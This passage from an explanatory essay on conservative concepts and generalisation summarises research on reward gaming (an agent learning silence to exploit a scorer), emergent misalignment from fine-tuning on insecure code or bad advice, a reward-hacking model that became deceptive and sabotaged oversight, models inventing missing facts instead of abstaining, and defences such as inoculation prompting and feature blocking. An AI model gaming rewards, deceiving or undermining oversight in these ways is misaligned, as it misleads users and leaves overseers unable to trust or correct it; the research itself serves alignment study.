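The theorem is about an ideal imitator that nobody could run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation while the original model wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The agent could depart from the original model by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats, depending on the run.

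With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more replies before the conversation reached its maximum length. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the original model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used very little of the budget.

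With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. But 10 nats is still enough for an agent to always do something the original model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitated them.

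Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose the original teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89%.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using its budget to switch to simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple. Mixtral is also an old model, and the team used only six trained agents after discarding one that learned poorly.

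Cohen and colleagues propose staying close to a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose the person either presses the button or waits, and three models put the probability of pressing at 0%, 1% and 5%. The pessimistic imitator never presses, waits 95% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 5%.

If the person's true policy is among the plausible models, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within a certain divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person. But the agent has to ask more questions. The cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite number, so asking becomes rare, but the total number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the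 agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well enough to test the proposal on a large model.

### Adding more examples

Engineers who add new kinds of positive example usually want the system to allow more variation, and the size principle can do this. If the next random example in the number game is 21, "all odd numbers" is the only rule left, so the concept becomes much wider. But if it is 7, the probability that 21 belongs to the concept falls from 3.8% to 0.6%, because another draw from the same small range is further evidence that the concept is narrow.

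A fixed limit on unnaturalness can have the opposite effect, because new kinds of burrito make the old ones less common in the training set. If a factory makes only beef burritos and is exactly at its limit of 3 bits, doubling the number of equally common kinds raises its unnaturalness to 4 bits, so it has to stop even though its burritos haven't changed.

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor suggested raising the limit as the training set grows. Whether this weakens the guarantee depends on how harmful the new burritos are. Each extra bit doubles the permitted harm relative to the ordinary average. If the new kinds are harmless, adding them halves that average, so a limit of 4 bits permits no more harm than 3 bits did before. If they are as harmful as the old ones, the average stays the same and the permitted harm doubles.

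### Do we need separate properties?

We could argue that none of these properties has to be a goal in itself, because a learner with the correct probabilities and utilities would have all of them as far as they were useful. It would favour simple rules as much as its prior did. It would be conservative when a false positive would be very harmful, and it would ask when plausible rules disagreed and the answer mattered enough. When a new model of the world splintered a concept, the learner would assign a probability to each way of extending the concept, as it would to any other candidate rule.

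The cost example supports this argument, because the learner accepted 7, asked about 9 and rejected 21 without any separate instruction to be conservative or sensitive to ambiguity. The argument also explains why fixed rules can go wrong. A surgeon that knew how bad pain really is would have no reason to follow a rule that keeps it at familiar levels.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, because their agent maximises a reward function that differs from what people want. Even if the imitator's probabilities are the best possible, an agent with the wrong reward function will use them to choose the wrong actions.

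This seems right for an ideal learner, but correct probabilities and costs are strong assumptions. Hu assumes that all the probabilities are known exactly, but accepts that this may never be true of real problems. He adds that people may know the cost of an error from the application but usually don't know the cost of abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends different thresholds for different classes.

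Small errors in estimated probabilities often don't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the classifier only has to determine whether its answer has more than an 80% probability of being correct. The decision is the same whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

But the threshold gets closer to certainty as the stakes rise. If the penalty for a query is still 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong yes is a million, the learner should say yes only when its chance of being wrong is below one in five million. That chance depends on its prior, its sampling assumption and its list of candidate rules, and nobody can be confident that these are accurate to one part in five million. So the argument for relying on probabilities alone is weakest where a mistake would do the most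 harm.

### When the correct rule is missing

The learner's probabilities can be badly wrong if the correct rule isn't among its candidates. Suppose again that the person in the number game is thinking of "odd numbers that are not multiples of 7". The learner gives 7 a 98.6% chance of belonging to the category and wrongly classifies it as a member. The expected loss from this answer was 0.14, but the actual loss is 10. The learner also doesn't request the label for 7, which would have revealed the mistake.

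*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the problems that more training data won't solve. Considering a wider range of rules may help, but choosing them requires knowledge of the subject, and a more flexible model often needs more data.

A defender of the argument from costs could reply that the learner should reserve some probability for "none of these rules". Suppose that if none of the rules is correct, 7 is equally likely to be in or out of the category. Reserving just 1.3% brings the probability that 7 is in the category below 98%, so the learner asks. Reserving 5% makes the probability 96.2% for 7 and 6.1% for 21, so the learner asks about 7 and still rejects 21.

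This is a good reply, but the examples don't determine how much probability the learner should reserve. If a wrong yes has a loss of a million, a learner that reserves more than four in ten million will ask even when all the listed rules give yes. If it reserved the same amount for every new case, it would have to ask about nearly all of them.

Conservatism is still useful here, because it gives the learner a reason to trust its probabilities more in some cases than in others. A missing rule is probably more likely to disagree with the listed rules about a case unlike any of the examples, so the learner should reserve more probability in such cases. This is an assumption about the world, and it requires some measure of how similar two cases are.

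A separate filter can reject unfamiliar cases, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection, without using the classifier's output. They point out that this independence often makes the filter less effective, because it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes. But it also prevents the classifier's misplaced confidence from making the filter accept an unfamiliar case. A filter based on distance would probably have missed the mistake about 7, though, because 7 lies between two of the positive examples.

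## Must these properties be designed in, or do capable learners acquire them?

A learner that accurately estimated how likely and how bad its mistakes would be would act cautiously without a separate rule. In 2016, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far researchers could rely on this. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* treats conservative concepts as an open problem. Christiano (2016) argued in a comment on the burrito example that researchers could leave caution to the learner if it had a good enough judge.

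### Learning caution from a judge

Christiano separates two situations. In the first, a system has some examples of burritos, and engineers hope it will extend the concept to new objects as they intended. He felt hopeless about this. In the second, engineers have a judge, a process that can determine whether an object is a burrito if given enough time. Because they can run this process, the right answer for any new object is whatever the judge would decide, and the system only has to avoid mistakes in predicting that decision.

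When a judge evaluates what a system makes, caution can earn a higher reward. Suppose the system earns 1 for making a familiar burrito, which the judge is sure to accept. A cheaper design earns 1.5 if the judge accepts it, but loses 20 if the judge finds it poisonous. If the new design has a 5% chance of being poisonous, its expected reward is $0.95 \times 1.5 - 0.05 \times 20 = 0.425$, which is less than the 1 it would earn for the familiar burrito. The system should switch only if the chance of poison is below about 2.3%.

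Christiano argues that if "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system can use it to earn a high reward, so ordinary training should produce a system that behaves well. Engineers then wouldn't have to build in conservatism, though studying it might help them understand the learner's behaviour.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could have such a judge. A full criterion for good burritos would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power, and it seemed to him much simpler to generalise conservatively from sample burritos. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the system couldn't cheat, whether by seizing control of the reward signal or by using poisons that the judge's builders didn't know about. In the example above, a poison that the judge can't detect carries no penalty, so the system would earn 1.5 for the new design however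 poisonous it was. He raised these points partly as questions because he wasn't sure he had understood the argument.

Christiano replied that the answer depends on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but he thought it probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos. The judge doesn't have to check every burrito. If it checks a random 1%, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each check as the system uses to make a burrito, and this adds only 50% to the average computing power per burrito.

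He wasn't certain of this. He also accepted that just asking the judge to evaluate a burrito wouldn't be enough, and said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

Random checks are enough to train a system on its average reward, but they leave 99% of the burritos unchecked, so the argument works best when a few mistakes are acceptable. Yudkowsky's approach works without a judge but depends on the learner extending its examples narrowly.

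### From insecure code to general malice

Experiments that fine-tune language models provide evidence about learners that have only examples. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

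Both "write insecure code" and "be malicious" fit the 6,000 examples, but the two rules lead to different behaviour in nearly every other situation. A conservative learner would have adopted the first rule.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly incorrect or obviously incorrect answers. Models trained on either kind of incorrect answer became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

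Harmless training examples can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to express unusual tastes, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same questions with popular tastes as answers did not cause it.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scored each answer but the model never saw an example of a bad one. Because a score contains far less information than a written answer, they take the result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

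### Why does the broad rule win?

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests predicting a model's generalisation by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. For example, someone who keeps giving customers dangerous advice about their cars is probably also dishonest about money.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then tested the effect of strengthening each one. They selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Several of these responded to sarcasm, while the most powerful was most active on quotations from morally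 questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

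*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it more plausible that this part is a cause of the misalignment and doesn't just describe the result. But strengthening bad characters may be only part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken, and that restoring them can make a misaligned model behave well again.

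If a model already represents a malicious character, adopting that character may require a smaller change than learning to write insecure code while remaining helpful about everything else. This would be a form of simplicity bias, where a rule is simple if it can be stated briefly in terms of the features the model learned in earlier training. "Be malicious" might then be the simpler rule, even though it covers far more cases.

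Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control how much the model changes at each step. No schedule gave meaningfully better general behaviour while fitting the examples equally well. They tested only one model and data set, and the schedules may all have led to the same solution.

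Some of the misbehaviour may occur because fine-tuning can erase a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from the website Stack Exchange and found broad misalignment even with the answers that users had rated highest, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. But loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues produced strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

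The effect also depends on details that ought not to matter, such as the length of the answers. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal. *An Emergent Mirage* doesn't show that their result had the same cause, but it is a reason not to assume that so few examples would be enough in other cases.

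### Adding good examples can hide the problem

Engineers might try to correct how a model generalises by mixing ordinary, helpful conversations into its training data. At least three rules fit the insecure code examples, and helpful conversations rule out only one of them.

| Candidate rule | Request for code | Ordinary question in a code template | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code, otherwise be helpful | insecure code | helpful answer | helpful answer |
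| Be malicious whenever the context resembles code | insecure code | malicious answer | helpful answer |
| Always be malicious | insecure code | malicious answer | malicious answer |

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with various mixtures of training examples. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when it was instructed to write its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Lowering the share of insecure code to 20% only reduced this to 22.3%. With the same instruction, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time at the 90% share and 31.2% at the 20% share.

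They also built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. So the model had learned something broader than "poison fish recipes" but narrower than "be malicious".

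Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations had a similar problem. They could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. The helpful conversations had determined how the models answered ordinary questions, but not how they behaved in other cases.

### Do language models abstain when they should?

A capable learner might at least recognise when it lacks the information to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention her weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or leave the user's intention unclear.

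To make some of the questions, the team took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even if the model didn't refuse to answer. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly all on one data set of famous unknowns to almost none on a medical one.

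Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at similar rates, although models normally improve with size on other tests. The models seldom abstained on questions that had an answer, so their main fault was answering when they should have abstained.

Two models trained to reason at length were worse at abstaining, doing so 24% less on average than the models they were based on, even in mathematics and science. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on problems with answers but generally reduced abstention further. They sometimes expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer.

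*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. For these models, detecting that a problem is unsolvable and acting on that seem to be separate abilities, and ambiguity sensitivity needs both.

A carefully written instruction made the models in AbstentionBench abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The results still count against the idea that models learn to abstain simply by becoming more capable, because accuracy improved in several comparisons while abstention did not.

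### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Engineers can change how a model generalises without giving it new examples of the disputed cases. In one method, inoculation prompting, they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave the request out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues showed that an instruction in the training prompts can change which habits a model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training prompt began "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

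This probably works because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. Training reduces the loss $-\ln p$, which is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. Because the model can fit the example by following the instruction, training puts little pressure on it to change its behaviour in general.

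The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks and the unusual tastes, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. For the insecure code, describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded description that left out the errors did not. In another test, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the team had taught the model that fact.

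Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose *Inoculation Prompting* shares its main title with Tan and colleagues' paper, applied the method to a case much like the tank photographs. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using examples in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored lower. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. When they told the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience, it kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. An instruction about the wrong feature, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the engineers had to know which unwanted rule the model was likely to learn.

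The method also helped when all the training examples were bad. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs written to pass one visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

They suggest choosing an instruction by measuring how strongly each candidate produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of the five cases they checked, this measure correlated with how well the instruction worked, with a coefficient of at least 0.57. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In a test meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, changing "behave" to "respond" in an instruction to behave as if the user's solution were right made it much less effective.

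The method had other drawbacks. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that using the method on harmless data reduced a model's ability to follow instructions in one setting but not in another.

The unwanted behaviour can also return. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" still caused broad misalignment in inoculated models, although that prompt had not appeared in their training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, even an innocent instruction can bring the behaviour back if its form resembles the one used in training, and so can an instruction with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had written its own training answers or when the examples included reasoning.

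### Blocking an unwanted concept

Engineers can also act on the concept inside the network. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, prevent fine-tuning from strengthening features associated with misalignment. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on bad financial advice, so that it becomes broadly misaligned.
2. Compare it with the original, and find features that can make the original misaligned when strengthened and improve the bad copy when reversed.
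3. Fine-tune a fresh copy with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction.

For features that become stronger with misalignment, we can write the loss for each piece of text as

$$\text{errors} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2.$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the new model, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature's activity rises from 2 to 2.5, the penalty adds $0.25\lambda$ to the loss, but if it falls to 1.5, the penalty adds nothing. For features that become weaker with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

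The main tests used 20 features in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. The goal was for the model to learn exactly the narrow rule of giving bad advice about one subject and behaving well otherwise. With ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice, 40% of its answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. With a very strong penalty it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

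The features found with financial advice also worked for other subjects. One setting reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six of them. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, this was a better trade-off than inoculation prompting or a limit on divergence from the original model.

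But misalignment gradually came back when they trained for longer. Other features in the same layer could now produce it, so the model seemed to have learned another way to represent much the same rule. Blocking those features as well kept misalignment lower. The method also requires engineers to know about the problem beforehand, because they need a misaligned copy of the model and a set of prompts that reveal its behaviour.

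### Giving reasons

Developers can also write down principles and explain the reasons for them, as Anthropic did in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models. A reason can settle cases that neither the examples nor a specific rule would cover. For example, a rule against putting botulinum toxin in burritos doesn't mention ricin, but the reason for the rule, that someone will eat the burrito, applies to both poisons. The same reason explains why a plastic burrito is acceptable in a shop window but not on a plate.

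This works only if the model learns to apply the reason. Some indirect evidence comes from Betley and colleagues, who trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes and did not find emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues think the explanation acted as a kind of inoculation, because a helpful assistant could have good reasons to write flawed code for a class.

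Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found significant misalignment when they added similar statements about education to unrelated questions. The stated purpose had changed how the model generalised, but the model had also learned to associate the wording with bad behaviour. Adding a reason to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it as a reason. These were short explanations attached to bad examples, though, and a document of principles combined with good examples may well work better.

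### How far does this settle the 2016 dispute?

The results from insecure code support Christiano's pessimism about learning from examples alone. The models could represent a narrow rule but usually learned a broader one. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's position, because he wanted researchers to design conservative learners, and ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to be conservative. *BLOCK-EM* suggests that design can help, but its method worked by targeting a known mistake, whereas a conservative concept was supposed to protect against mistakes nobody had thought of.

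The results on abstention are more relevant to learning from a judge. Kirichenko and colleagues examined a model after each stage of training and found that the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, reduced abstention. This may be because such rewards usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other response, so a model with even a 10% chance of being right should guess. If a wrong answer instead scored -1 and abstaining scored 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

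This is consistent with Christiano's argument, because training does not push a learner to become cautious if its judge never rewards caution. But it means engineers still have to design for caution when they build the judge.

Yudkowsky's worry about cheating also has some support. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly misaligned. An automatic test for code is much weaker than the judge Christiano had in mind, so the result doesn't show that his judge would fail. None of these experiments trained a model with a judge that was more capable than the model and could rule on any unfamiliar case.

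Even a good judge would struggle to correct misbehaviour that depends on rare cues. Suppose a cue appears in one conversation in 10,000, and the model misbehaves in 22% of those conversations. A judge that checks a random 1% of all conversations would see the misbehaviour about once in every 4.5 million conversations, so training would have very few examples to correct. The judge would do better if it were directed to cases where plausible rules disagree. Christiano accepted that methods for identifying ambiguity could help a learner avoid mistakes, though he expected that the learner could identify some of the ambiguity itself.
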